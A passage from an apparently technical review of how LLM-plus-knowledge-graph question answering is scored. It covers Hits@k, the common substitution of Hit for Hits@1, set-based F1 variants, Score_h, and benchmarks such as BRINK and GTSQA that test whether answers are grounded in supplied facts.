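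In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used token probabilities to measure stored knowledge. They put questions from Head-to-Tail to nine open models, told them to reply "unsure" if they didn't know, and counted a question as a hit if any of the *k* most probable tokens matched the reference answer. For LLaMA3-70B, on questions about the most frequent tenth of entities in DBpedia (a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia), Hits@k was 92.1%, but the model's written answers were right only 11.2% of the time. Tao and colleagues concluded that models store far more knowledge than they express.

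The 92.1% is for *k* = 100, and it drops to 57.8% for *k* = 5. The matching rule was also very loose, since a token only had to share three consecutive characters with the answer. For example, "201" would match 2014, even though 2011 also starts with "201".

If each of the hundred tokens per question had a 2.5% chance of matching the answer by accident, independently of the others, 92% of questions would score a hit by chance alone. The paper gives no chance baseline, so the real rate is unknown. One could estimate it by comparing each list of tokens with the answer to a different question of the same type. If 80% of those mismatched pairs scored a hit, the adjustment that Hoyt and colleagues proposed would turn 92.1% into about 0.6.

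Other results in the paper fit the suspicion that accidental matches matter:

- Qwen2-1.5B, a very small model, had a Hits@100 of 75.3% on the same questions, though only 1.2% of its written answers were right.
- For LLaMA3-70B, Hits@100 fell only from 92.1% to 87.9% between the most and least frequent entities, while the accuracy of its written answers fell by almost half, from 11.2% to 6.0%.
- On questions about books, the smaller LLaMA3-8B beat LLaMA3-70B by 67.8% to 44.2%.

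Hits@k ranks models differently than accuracy does. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that Hits@k captures a real internal property, but a noisy measure would also produce a different ranking.

Accidental matches probably do not explain all the hits, since at the 2.5% rate only 12% of questions would score a hit with *k* = 5, far below 57.8%. But even a genuine match may show only that the model predicts, for example, a place name of a certain form.

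A second experiment in the paper is better evidence of hidden knowledge. Tao and colleagues discarded "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, took the most probable remaining token, and let the model continue from there. LLaMA3-70B's share of correct answers rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, so it had evidently been declining some questions that it could answer. However, this gain of about 12 points is much smaller than the 81 points Hits@100 had suggested. The paper also does not report how many wrong answers replaced "unsure", which a user would need to know before choosing this method.

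### A separate reranker

The fourth source of order is a second model that sorts the first model's candidates. Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, tested this on Mintaka, a set of complex factual questions. They left out yes/no and counting questions and generated candidates by diverse beam search with 200 beams. A program found the shortest paths in Wikidata between the entities in the question and each candidate, and turned them into text. A ranker built on MPNet, a small text-encoding model, learned to predict which candidates were right.

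Salnikov and colleagues also tried majority voting and a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the ranker. The percentages below are for candidates from T5-Large, the smallest of their four answering models. The rows differ only in the order of the candidates.

| Order of candidates | Hits@1 | Hits@2 | Hits@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.8 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Majority vote | 22.1 | 34.2 | 38.8 |
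| Original beam order | 24.0 | 35.8 | 40.2 |
| MPNet, question and answer only | 36.6 | 54.4 | 61.3 |
| MPNet, with graph paths | 39.0 | 56.7 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, question and answer only | 41.4 | 50.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with graph paths | 39.3 | 49.5 | 53.9 |

The original beam order ranked correct answers much better than chance, and both rankers improved on it greatly. The graph paths contributed little to that improvement, adding 2.3 points to MPNet's Hits@1 and lowering Qwen's by 2.1. The gains were smaller for Mixtral, a stronger answering model, and some of the simpler rerankers made its results slightly worse.

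An answer's place at the top of the list reflects the ranker's confidence, not that of the model that wrote the candidates. A correct answer in first place also doesn't show faithfulness to the graph, because the answering model never saw the paths. The ranker can only reorder existing candidates, so Hits@1 can't exceed the share of lists that contain a correct answer.

### Candidate lists and written answers

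Salnikov and colleagues justify reporting Hits@N (their name for Hits@k) by comparing two imaginary systems, one that ranks the right answer second and one that ranks it tenth. They argue that the first is much more useful to the user. This is true if the user sees the ranked list, but a user who sees only the top answer gets a wrong one from both systems.

The best order in the table also depends on how many answers the application shows. Qwen without graph paths is best for showing one answer, and MPNet with graph paths is best for showing two or three. In the example with ranks 1, 2 and 10, Hits@10 is perfect, but someone who reads only the first answer to each question gets a wrong answer to two of the three.

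Printing the whole ranked list as the answer would not make Hits@k a measure of faithfulness, because the items on a ranked list are alternatives, while a written answer usually asserts all of its items. A search page that shows 2011 above 2010 leaves the reader to choose between them. Answer 3 asserts both years, and its Hits@2 is 1 even though one of them is false.

Ranking measures also don't account for support unless an answer needs it to be judged right. TREC required support in 2002. Each answer came with a document, and Voorhees records that assessors marked an answer "not supported" if it was correct but the document did not back it up. Such answers earned no credit. Under that rule, the 2014 in Answer 2 would have failed at any rank because no triple supports it.

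## What papers compute when they report Hits@1

Many papers that combine language models with knowledge graphs report a score called Hits@1 but compute Hit, which accepts a reference answer anywhere in the output. Hit can't be lower than Hits@1 on the same answers. For RoG, a common baseline in later papers, Hit is five to six points higher.

### From written text to a hit

*Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoG, in which a fine-tuned language model proposes sequences of relations that might lead from the question to its answer, such as "mascot of" followed by "championships". A program follows these sequences through Freebase, and the model reads the resulting paths and writes an answer. The paper defines Hits@1 as the share of questions "whose top-1 predicted answer is correct" and reports 85.7% on WebQSP and 62.6% on CWQ.

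The model's answer is ordinary text, which may be one name, a list or several sentences. Scoring usually goes as follows:

1. The program splits the text into items, for example at commas or line breaks, or leaves it whole.
2. It normalizes the text and the reference answers.
3. It looks for each reference answer among the items, or anywhere in the unsplit text.
4. If it finds at least one, the question counts as a success.

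None of these steps picks out a first choice. Let *P*ᵢ be the list of items in the answer to question *i*, *A*ᵢ the set of reference answers and *n* the number of questions. The two measures are then:

- *Hits@1* = (number of questions for which the first item of *P*ᵢ is in *A*ᵢ) / *n*
- *Hit* = (number of questions for which any item of *P*ᵢ is in *A*ᵢ) / *n*

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Discriminative Reasoning for Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, give both formulas and call the second a miscalculation of Hits@1. In their example, the reference answer is "apple" and the model answers "pear, apple, banana". The table adds two answers to the Lou Seal question, whose reference answers are 2010, 2012 and 2014.

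| Answer | Hits@1 | Hit, after splitting | Hit, by text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pear, apple, banana" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. "2011 and 2010." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. "The team did not win in 2010; it won in 2011." | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The middle score for Answer 5 depends on where the program splits the text. If it treats the whole sentence as one item, nothing matches. If it splits at spaces, one item is "2010" and the answer passes. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) splits at commas, spaces or line breaks "as appropriate", so even a published protocol can leave the splitting rule unclear.

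Text search also produces false matches of its own, such as "Niger" inside "Nigeria".

### How common the substitution is

Zhou and colleagues compared the definitions in earlier papers with the official code. The papers on RoG, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever all describe their main measure as Hits@1, but none of the three programs ranks answers. The code for RoG and GNN-RAG counts a response as correct if a reference answer appears anywhere in the generated text. Zhou and colleagues also found that "accuracy" means exact match in some studies and substring matching in others, and that some papers cite previous work instead of giving a definition.

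Li and colleagues had noticed the same problem. They write in a footnote that the baselines "claim to report Hit@1, but they actually compute Hit", and report the two measures in separate columns.

Other papers copy the scores under either name. ToG, a system in which a language model explores the graph step by step, has a published score of 82.6% on WebQSP. Xu, Chen and colleagues list that figure as Hits@1, while Li and colleagues and Mavromatis and colleagues list it as Hit. Mavromatis and colleagues also label one of their own results, 86.6%, as "Hit" in their main table and "Hit@1" in an appendix. A column of Hits@1 scores in this literature may therefore contain both measures.

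### RoG's reported and recomputed scores

Xu, Chen and colleagues reran RoG and counted only the first item of each answer. RoG scored 0.795 on WebQSP, compared with 0.857 in the original paper, and 0.567 on CWQ, compared with 0.626. In a note to their table, they write that the original figures were "not calculated in the right way" and link to a response from RoG's author.

These drops of 6.2 and 5.9 points might not come entirely from the formula, because a rerun can differ from the original in other ways, such as software versions or generation settings. Recall is a rough check because it doesn't depend on which item comes first. RoG's average recall on WebQSP was 75.8% in the original paper and 75.6% in the rerun, and on CWQ it was 58.2% and 57.3%. The rerun evidently found nearly the same reference answers, which suggests that the formula explains most of the drop.

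Li and colleagues provide better evidence, because they computed both measures on the same RoG outputs, using only questions whose answers are in the graph. Hit was 88.9% and Hits@1 was 82.6% on WebQSP, compared with 66.2% and 61.2% on CWQ. The formula alone accounts for these differences of about 6 and 5 points. They also reran RoG on the full test sets and got a Hit of 86.7% on WebQSP and 61.9% on CWQ, within about a point of the scores originally reported as "Hits@1".

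Changing the training data can also lower RoG's score. The published model was trained on questions from both benchmarks, and over half of the WebQSP test questions, or variants of them, appear in CWQ's training set. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate copy of RoG for each benchmark. On the WebQSP questions with answers in the graph, the WebQSP copy had a Hit of 84.0% and a Hits@1 of 77.6%. The published model's Hit of 88.9% is 11.3 points higher than that Hits@1, with 4.9 points due to the retraining and 6.4 to the different formula.

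The choice of formula can also change which system appears better. Xu, Chen and colleagues' system, READS, has a Hits@1 of 0.840 on WebQSP. That is lower than RoG's published score but 4.5 points higher than the recomputed one.

The gap between Hit and Hits@1 varies between models, so subtracting six points from every published Hit would not solve the problem. Li and colleagues tested several models with their system, SubgraphRAG, which selects the most relevant triples and puts them in the prompt. On WebQSP, the gap was 5.0 points with GPT-4o, 3.8 with Llama 3.1 8B and 2.0 with Llama 3.1 70B. The 8B model scored higher than the 70B model on Hit (88.6% to 87.9%) but lower on Hits@1 (84.8% to 85.9%).

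### How long lists raise Hit

Adding an item to an answer can raise Hit but never lower it. Suppose each question has one reference answer and a model lists *k* different guesses. The first guess has a 30% chance of being right, and each later one has a 30% chance if all the earlier ones were wrong. Hit is then 1 − 0.7ᵏ on average. Since at most one guess can be right, mean precision is this value divided by *k*.

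| Guesses per question | Hits@1 | Hit | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 51% | 26% | 34% |
| 3 | 30% | 66% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% | 17% | 28% |
| 10 | 30% | 97% | 10% | 18% |

The model has no more knowledge in the last row than in the first. F1 also rises with a little of this guessing, peaking at two guesses.

A baseline in the paper by Mavromatis and colleagues shows the one-way effect. It takes the answers that a model gives without the graph and adds the results of a database query that the model wrote. Across three models and three sets of questions, the combined Hit was never below that of the model's direct answers, and in four of the nine cases the two were identical. Adding answers can't lower Hit, no matter how many wrong entities the queries return.

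Long lists also help with questions that ask for one item out of several. CWQ has a version of the Lou Seal question that asks when the team *last* won the World Series. The answer in Freebase is 2014, but a model that lists 2010, 2012 and 2014 scores a hit without identifying the latest.

In an experiment in the RoG paper, Luo and colleagues removed the answering step, in which the model reads the paths, and returned every entity that the paths led to. On CWQ, recall rose from 58.2% to 67.9%, while precision fell from 57.7% to 18.9%. They did not report Hit for this variant, but it must be at least as high as recall, because any question with a recall above zero counts as a full hit. With the same matching rule, the variant's Hit was therefore at least 67.9%, which is higher than the complete system's headline Hit score of 62.6%.

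Two systems with nearly the same Hit can also differ greatly in how many wrong answers they give. On the 1,559 WebQSP questions with answers in the graph, the jointly trained RoG had a Hit of 88.9% and SubgraphRAG with Llama 3.1 8B had 88.6%. RoG gave 10,206 answers, of which 4,605 were wrong, or about three per question. SubgraphRAG gave 5,850 answers, of which 1,397 were wrong, or fewer than one per question.

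However, RoG's longer lists also contained more right answers, with 5,601 in total, 1,148 more than SubgraphRAG's. Many WebQSP questions have several reference answers, and a system has to give a long list to cover them.

### Precision, recall and F1 over sets

Set-based scores count both the wrong items in an answer and the missing ones. They apply the precision, recall and F1 formulas from the first section to the set of items in the answer. For the Lou Seal question, suppose that a person reads each answer and extracts the years in which it says the team won:

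| | Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "2010 and 2012." | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 2 | "2010, 2012 and 2014." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | "2011 and 2010." | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 4 | "I don't know." | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | "The team did not win in 2010; it won in 2011." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three answers all have a Hit of 1 but different F1 scores. Answer 4 contains no years, so its precision is zero divided by zero, and the scorer has to assign it a value.

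A benchmark then has to combine the scores for many questions, and "F1" turns out to be almost as ambiguous as "Hits@1":

- *Macro-F1* is usually the average of the F1 scores for the individual questions. Zhou and colleagues define their F1 this way.
- *Micro-F1* pools the answers to all questions. It equals 2 × (right answers given) / (all answers given + all reference answers).
- Xu, Chen and colleagues also use the name macro-F1, but they first average precision and recall over all questions and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages.

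The third method can give much higher scores than the first. Suppose that a system has precision 1 and recall 0.1 on one question, and precision 0.1 and recall 1 on another. F1 is 0.18 on each question, so the average F1 is 0.18. Precision and recall each average 0.55, so their harmonic mean is also 0.55. On WebQSP, the harmonic mean of RoG's published precision and recall is 75.3%, while its published F1 is 70.8%.

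Micro-F1 gives more weight to questions with many answers. A question with a hundred reference answers can affect it as much as a hundred questions with one answer each. The micro-F1 scores that Li and colleagues report imply that their 1,559 WebQSP questions have about 13,300 reference answers in total, or 8.5 per question. From that total, one can work out pooled recall for the two systems with nearly equal Hit:

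| | RoG, jointly trained | SubgraphRAG with Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 88.9% | 88.6% |
| Pooled precision | 54.9% | 76.1% |
| Pooled recall | 42.2% | 33.5% |
| Micro-F1 | 47.7% | 46.6% |
| Macro-F1 | 72.0% | 72.1% |

RoG gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the other system, but neither version of F1 shows this because RoG's higher recall offsets its lower precision. Readers who care about wrong answers need to see precision separately.

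Faults in the reference list also affect set-based scores, so an answer with all eight of the franchise's titles would have an F1 of only 0.55. These scores don't measure faithfulness, since Answer 2 gets full marks.

### The case for Hit

Hit is practical when models write free text, because a program can compute it by searching the output for the reference answers. The same search gives recall, but precision also requires the program to identify every other answer in the output. When Luo and colleagues tested RoG's planning step with models they had not fine-tuned, they reported only "Hits@1" and recall, because it was hard to tell how many answers the output contained.

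Hit also tolerates incomplete reference lists. The answer with all eight titles would pass, as would a correct answer followed by an explanation that mentions other entities. When many reference lists are incomplete, precision may penalize a system for giving correct answers that the lists omit.

Mavromatis and colleagues compared Hit with a judge model's grades for their system, BYOKG-RAG, on 500 questions each from WebQSP and CWQ. On WebQSP, Hit was 86.6% and the judge's score was 86.8%, a net difference of one question. On CWQ, Hit was 73.6% and the judge's score was 74.2%, a net difference of three questions.

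The close match between the totals is encouraging, but disagreements in both directions could have cancelled out. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had also written the answers. If it accepted any answer that contained at least one of the reference answers, as Hit does, the comparison could not show whether long lists had inflated the score.

A second comparison in the same paper addresses long lists more directly. On WebQSP questions for which BYOKG-RAG had proposed paths that exist in the graph, Hit was 80.2% and F1 was 78.8%. F1 is zero whenever Hit is zero, so if both scores cover the same questions, F1 averaged about 98% on questions with a hit. Those answers were therefore nearly complete and contained few wrong items. The same calculation for the jointly trained RoG, using Li's figures, gives 81%, so Hit summarizes BYOKG-RAG's answers better than it summarizes RoG's.

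Hit can also be good enough to detect a large effect within one study. Zhou and colleagues built BRINK, a benchmark that removes the triple stating an answer but leaves other triples from which a system can infer it. RoG's Hit fell from 69.5% with the complete graph to 63.0% with the incomplete one. PoG, which breaks a question into smaller goals, fell from 57.6% to 45.3%. F1 also fell for both systems, so the missing triples hurt performance by either measure. However, PoG lost almost twice as many points as RoG on Hit (12.3 and 6.6), but only slightly more on F1 (11.7 and 10.7).

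When questions have several answers, Hit can hide almost all of the effect of removing triples from a graph. One of BRINK's graphs describes family relationships, and a question about someone's brothers may have four right answers, with the triple for one of them removed. A system can still score a hit by naming another brother. Zhou and colleagues tested GoG, a system that fills gaps in a graph from the model's own knowledge. On the family questions, its Hit was 0.60 with the complete graph and 0.58 with the incomplete one, but the share of those hits that included the answer whose triple had been removed fell from 96% to 28%.

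## Right answers that the supplied facts do not support

Answer 2 to the Lou Seal question, "2010, 2012 and 2014", gets full marks on exact match, F1, Hit and Hits@1, yet no triple in its source mentions 2014. The case against treating such scores as evidence of faithfulness has three premises:

1. *Reference measures ignore the source.* If someone put the missing 2014 triple back into the prompt, Answer 2 would become faithful, but none of its scores would change.
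2. *A model can be right without the source's support.* It may have learned the Giants' titles in training. It may also have guessed, since a model that sees 2010 and 2012 could simply continue the pattern.
3. *Unsupported right answers are common.* If they were rare, a right answer would still be good evidence of a faithful one.

The first premise follows from the formulas, and few people would dispute the second. The third depends on the model and the questions, so researchers test it by removing the supplied facts and counting how many questions the model still answers correctly.

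### Taking the facts away

Li and colleagues ran this test on SubgraphRAG. They kept the answering model fixed and changed the triples it received. In one control, the model got no triples. In another, it got triples sampled at random. In the strictest, they also removed every random triple that contained a reference answer. The table shows Hit, in percent:

| Triples supplied | GPT-4o-mini, WebQSP | GPT-4o-mini, CWQ | Llama 3.1 8B, WebQSP | Llama 3.1 8B, CWQ |
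|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved by SubgraphRAG | 90.11 | 62.02 | 86.61 | 56.98 |
| None | 71.01 | 42.25 | 51.90 | 32.34 |
| Random | 68.37 | 39.82 | 60.14 | 35.85 |
| Random, answers removed | 49.63 | 30.70 | 33.54 | 22.71 |

The last row is the best evidence for the third premise. None of the supplied triples contained a reference answer, but GPT-4o-mini scored a hit on half of the WebQSP questions. Those hits must have come from memory, guesses or accidental string matches. If unsupported answers are right half the time in general, then finding that an answer is right would only double the odds that the source supports it, even if supported answers were always right.

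In the first two rows, GPT-4o-mini scored a hit on 90.11% of WebQSP questions with triples retrieved from the graph and on 71.01% without them. It must therefore have scored a hit both ways on at least 61% of questions (90.11 + 71.01 − 100), or about two thirds of its hits with retrieval. The triples turned a miss into a hit on at least 19% of questions and at most 29%. For the rest of the hits with retrieval, these totals don't show whether the model read the answer in the triples or remembered it.

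Hit also understates how much the triples helped on questions with several answers. Macro-F1 rose by 30 points, from 47.49 to 77.45, while Hit rose by 19. *TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for evaluating graph-based retrieval, includes a similar measure called KG Net Impact, which subtracts the grounding of answers produced without the retrieved triples from the grounding of answers produced with them.

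The measured gain from retrieval depends on the control. Retrieval adds 19 points to GPT-4o-mini's Hit on WebQSP compared with no triples, but 40 points compared with random triples that lack the answer. The irrelevant triples may have distracted the model, and may also have led it to decline, because SubgraphRAG prompts it to answer based on the triples. Canedo found that instructions alone can have a large effect. The control without triples is therefore a better estimate of what the model knows, while the control with random triples is a better estimate of how often it answers from memory when retrieval fails.

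Results with plain random triples are harder to interpret because some of the triples contain the answer. That probably explains why Llama did better on WebQSP with random triples than with none.

### Checking each answer against the retrieved triples

Controls give totals for a whole benchmark and don't identify the unsupported answers, so Li and colleagues also checked whether each answer appeared in the triples that the system had retrieved. On CWQ questions with answers in the graph, 10% of the right answers from the published RoG model (305 of 3,058) were missing from the retrieved triples. The figure was 12% for the copy of RoG trained on CWQ alone, and about 1% for SubgraphRAG with either Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4o-mini.

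On these questions, the published RoG gave 1,598 answers that did not appear in the retrieved triples. Of these, 19% were right, compared with 54% of the answers that did appear. An answer's absence from the triples is therefore a useful warning sign even for someone who cares only about correctness.

These counts are a lower bound on unsupported answers, since a name can appear in the triples without supporting the answer. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) gives the example "What is the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild?", whose answer is "saint". Wikidata also links Gregory himself to "saint", so a system could retrieve only that triple and have the right answer in its prompt without any information about the grandchild.

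The graph lacks the answers to another 683 CWQ questions. RoG declined none of these, nor any of the 2,848 questions whose answers the graph contains. SubgraphRAG with Llama declined 29% of the 683 and 7% of the 2,848. With GPT-4o-mini, it declined 20% and 7%. Both versions were somewhat sensitive to missing evidence, but they still answered most of the 683 questions.

The Hit metric counts right answers even when the supplied facts do not support them. The published RoG's Hit was 61.94% on all 3,531 CWQ test questions and 66.22% on the 2,848 with answers in the graph, which implies about 301 hits on the remaining 683, or 44%. The same calculation gives 196 hits, or 29%, for SubgraphRAG with GPT-4o-mini. Some of these hits may be loose string matches. Others may come from RoG's fine-tuning, since over 60% of the test questions have answers that also appear in CWQ's training set.

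*KG-Guard* (2026) proposes a hallucination detector for knowledge-graph answers. If a system retrieved none of the reference answers, KG-Guard counts every answer it gives as a hallucination, so a reply that counts as a success under Hit can be a hallucination under this rule.

### Score_h, rule by rule

Li and colleagues proposed a score of their own, Score_h, to reward answers grounded in the graph. They adapted it from the scoring scheme of CRAG, a benchmark for retrieval-augmented systems. The rules depend on whether the graph contains the reference answer:

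| | Graph contains the answer | Graph lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| System declines | 0 | +1 |
| Each right answer | +1 | −1 or −1.5, as below |
| Each wrong answer | −1 | −1 if it appears in the retrieved triples, −1.5 if not |

The score averages the points over the answers given to each question, then averages these results over all questions and rescales the final average to run from 0 to 100.

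The first column does not depend on the retrieved triples, so a right answer gets full credit even if the system never retrieved the facts that support it. Freebase contains the Giants' 2014 title, so Answer 2 gets (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1, the maximum. Answer 1 also gets 1, because Score_h does not penalize omissions. Answer 3 gives one right year and one wrong one, so it gets 0, the same score as "I don't know".

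If Freebase had lacked the Giants' titles, each year in Answer 2 would have scored −1.5, so the credit for a remembered answer depends on parts of the graph that the model was not given.

The paper does not specify which raw averages correspond to 0 and 100. The natural choice is the full range of the rules, from −1.5 to +1, which gives

Score_h = 100 × (raw average + 1.5) / 2.5

One published result supports this choice. On WebQSP questions with answers in the graph, Llama 3.1 8B had a Hit of 11.43% and a Score_h of 63.45 when given triples from a weak retriever. If the range were −1 to +1, that score would correspond to a raw average of 0.27, but a system with hits on 11% of these questions can't average more than 0.11. With the wider range, the raw average is 0.09.

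A system that declined every question in the full CWQ test set would earn +1 on 683 questions and 0 on the rest, for a raw average of 0.193 and a Score_h of 67.7. The two best systems in the paper scored 67.71 and 67.62. On WebQSP, where the graph lacks the answers to only 69 of 1,628 questions, the same system would score 61.7, far below the best result of 85.57.

The paper's tables list Score_h under the subsets of questions whose answers are in the graph. If Score_h covers only those questions, a model that always declined to answer would score 60, still higher than the published RoG's 55.15 on CWQ.

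The metrics in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) avoid both problems. The correctness score gives no credit for right answers that are absent from the retrieved documents, so Answer 2 would get no credit for 2014. The refusal score averages two F1 scores, one for declining unanswerable questions and one for attempting answerable ones. A system that always declines gets zero on the second.

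Another option is to score the step that produced the answer. The Knowledge Grounded Rate, from *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026), gives an answer 1 if it comes entirely from a graph query, 0.5 if the model used its own knowledge to choose among the graph's results, and 0 if the model answered from memory. This works well when a program records each step separately, but it is harder to apply when a model reads triples and writes an answer in one step, because the record doesn't show whether the model used its memory.

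### BRINK: removing facts that a system could infer

Deleting facts from a graph tests whether a system depends on them, but can also make a question unanswerable. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024), which introduced GoG, randomly deleted 20% to 80% of each question's crucial triples, along with every other relation between the two entities in each deleted triple. Zhou and colleagues objected that such methods don't guarantee that enough evidence remains. A system's score may therefore fall because it reasoned badly or because it lacked the evidence to answer.

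They built BRINK to keep that evidence in place:

1. A program called AMIE3 searches the complete graph for rules, such as "if X has parent Z, and Z has child Y, then X has sibling Y".
2. For each rule, another program finds up to 30 cases in which both the conditions and the conclusion are in the graph. It deletes the conclusion and keeps the conditions.
3. GPT-4 writes a question about each deleted triple. The reference list includes every right answer in the complete graph.
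4. Random numbers replace the names of entities, as in "Who is 139's brother?", so that a model can't recall facts about them from its original training.

The *hard answer* is the one whose triple is missing. *Hits@Hard* is the share of questions for which the output includes the hard answer, and the *Hard Hits Rate* is Hits@Hard divided by Hit. Suppose the Lou Seal source still lacked the Giants' triple for 2014 but included (2014 World Series, champion, San Francisco Giants). The hard answer would be 2014. Answers 1 and 2 would both score a hit, but only Answer 2 would count towards Hits@Hard.

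The Hard Hits Rate fell for all six main systems on all three of BRINK's graphs when the direct triples were missing. RoG and GNN-RAG, which were trained on each graph's questions, lost less than PoG and ToG, which were not. GoG usually missed the hard answer on the incomplete family graph. It did even worse on FB15k-237, where its Hits@Hard (Hit multiplied by the Hard Hits Rate) fell from about 26% to 5%.

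The Hard Hits Rate should be reported with Hits@Hard. If a question has only one right answer, every hit includes the hard answer, so the rate is 100% however few such questions the system gets right. A fall in the rate therefore reflects questions with several right answers.

Zhou and colleagues also compared random numbers with official Freebase identifiers and ordinary names. The identifiers made almost no difference, but names raised F1 considerably. They concluded that the models relied heavily on memorized knowledge. Memorization is probably part of the explanation, but names also help a retriever match triples to a question and help a model interpret them. The comparison doesn't separate these effects from memorization.

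Random numbers don't remove facts learned during fine-tuning, either. RoG and GNN-RAG were trained on questions about the same graphs, with answers taken from the complete versions. They could have learned some of the missing facts that way, which might account for part of their advantage.

A bigger problem is that many of BRINK's inferences are only plausible. AMIE3 could keep a rule even if its conclusion was in the graph in only 30% of the cases where its conditions held. (Incomplete graphs make good rules look worse, so the true reliability may be higher.) The sibling rule, applied literally, makes everyone their own sibling. Another rule implies that the budget of *Annie Hall* was in US dollars because the film is American, the United States contains New York, and New York reports its economic output in dollars. BRINK's questions cover only conclusions that were in the complete graph,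 but a system with the incomplete graph can't distinguish these from the rule's false conclusions. BRINK counts it as a failure when a cautious system declines to infer them, even though the system may be faithful in the strict sense of entailment.

To check that the questions were answerable, Zhou and colleagues gave models the relevant triples and the rule. GPT-4o then found the hard answer in 90% to 94% of cases, and GPT-3.5-turbo in 84% to 88%. The models can therefore apply a rule they are given, but the systems under test had to work out the rule for themselves.

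BRINK's scores also combine retrieval and reasoning. In an analysis of the errors, the system had failed to retrieve any path to the answer in about 70% of cases, and had a path but still answered wrongly in 30%. *MissDiag* (2026) argues that a fall in score on such tests can reflect the missing evidence, the system's response to it or the evaluation protocol. It found that removing evidence close to the answer lowered scores most consistently, while removing context around the question's starting point sometimes raised them.

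### GTSQA: listing the facts that an answer needs

Cattaneo and colleagues' GTSQA takes a different approach by storing the exact triples needed to answer each question. As with KGQAGen, a language model writes the questions from Wikidata and a program checks the answers by running database queries. The 1,622 test questions are *minimal*, meaning the answer depends on every entity named in the question and every triple stored for it.

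This makes it possible to score retrieval separately. *Triple recall* is the share of the needed triples that a system retrieved, and *triple precision* is the share of its retrieved triples that were needed. All the systems below used GPT-5-mini to write the final answer. The first four columns are percentages. "Answer retrieved" means that the retrieved triples included at least one right answer.

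| System | Hit | Answer retrieved | Triple recall | Triple precision | Triples per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 31.44 | – | – | – | – |
| PoG | 41.74 | 35.76 | 36.07 | 37.14 | 4 |
| ToG | 53.02 | 36.13 | 32.78 | 7.00 | 8 |
| RoG | 67.47 | 72.91 | 54.69 | 24.04 | 72 |
| SubgraphRAG | 78.24 | 85.33 | 79.09 | 1.29 | 200 |

ToG answered 53% of the questions correctly, but the triples it retrieved contained a right answer for only 36%. So for at least 17% of the questions, nearly a third of those it got right, ToG gave a right answer that was not in the retrieved triples. RoG and SubgraphRAG may also have given unsupported right answers, but their totals don't show whether they did.

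SubgraphRAG had the highest Hit but the lowest precision. About 197 of every 200 triples it retrieved were unneeded. Missing evidence seems to have hurt more than irrelevant evidence, at least for a model as capable as GPT-5-mini. But the systems retrieved very different numbers of triples, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of precision.

The model's memory still affects Hit scores on GTSQA because the questions use real names. GPT-5-mini's score of 31% without retrieved triples is a rough measure of this effect. On the older Mintaka questions, GPT-5-mini scored 79.12% alone and 79.69% with triples from RoG's retriever. RoG scored higher on Mintaka than on GTSQA, even though its retriever added less than a point on Mintaka and 36 points on GTSQA.

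Triple recall can also be too strict. For the question "Which country is home to the administrative region that includes Nieuw-Weerdinge?", the stored path goes from the village of Nieuw-Weerdinge to the municipality of Emmen and then to the Netherlands. Wikidata also links the village directly to the Netherlands. A system that retrieved only the direct link would have a triple recall of zero, although most people would accept that link as support.

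Even perfect triple recall shows only that the evidence was in the prompt. The model could have produced the answer from its training data without using any of that evidence. Testing for this requires altering the source and checking whether the answer changes.

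## Scoring an answer claim by claim

Answer 2 to the Lou Seal question names three years, and its source supports two of them. A single verdict on the whole answer can't show this partial support, and the problem grows with the answer's length. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A *claim-level support score* grades each piece separately and reports the share that is supported.

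### From an answer to a score

Most claim-level measures follow the same steps:

1. *Split the answer.* A language model breaks it into short claims. "Bridget Moynahan is an American actress, model and producer" becomes four: she is American, an actress, a model and a producer.
2. *Make each claim understandable alone.* "2014" can't be checked until the question supplies the rest: "The San Francisco Giants won the World Series in 2014."
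3. *Fetch evidence.* This is either the source that the answering model received or material from outside, such as Wikipedia or a web search.
4. *Label each claim.* A verifier, usually another language model, decides whether the evidence supports it. Some verifiers also separate claims that the evidence contradicts from those it doesn't settle.
5. *Average.* If *s* of *n* claims have support, the score is *s*/*n*.

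The score measures faithfulness if step 3 uses evidence from the supplied source, and factuality if it uses evidence from the world. The table shows both for the running example, with the labels a careful person would assign.

| | Answer | Claims | Supported by the three triples | Supported by the historical record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "2010 and 2012." | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | "2010, 2012 and 2014." | 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
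| 3 | "2011 and 2010." | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | "I don't know." | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| 5 | "The team did not win in 2010; it won in 2011." | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring against the triples finally ranks Answer 1 above Answer 2 and gives Answer 5 no credit for containing "2010". But neither column measures completeness, so the one-word answer "2010" would also score 1.

### FActScore and RAGAS

FActScore uses Wikipedia as its evidence, so it measures factuality. For a response *y*, let *f*(*y*) be the fraction of its claims that are supported. A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over all prompts, excluding abstentions. The automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and uses a language model to label the claim true or false.

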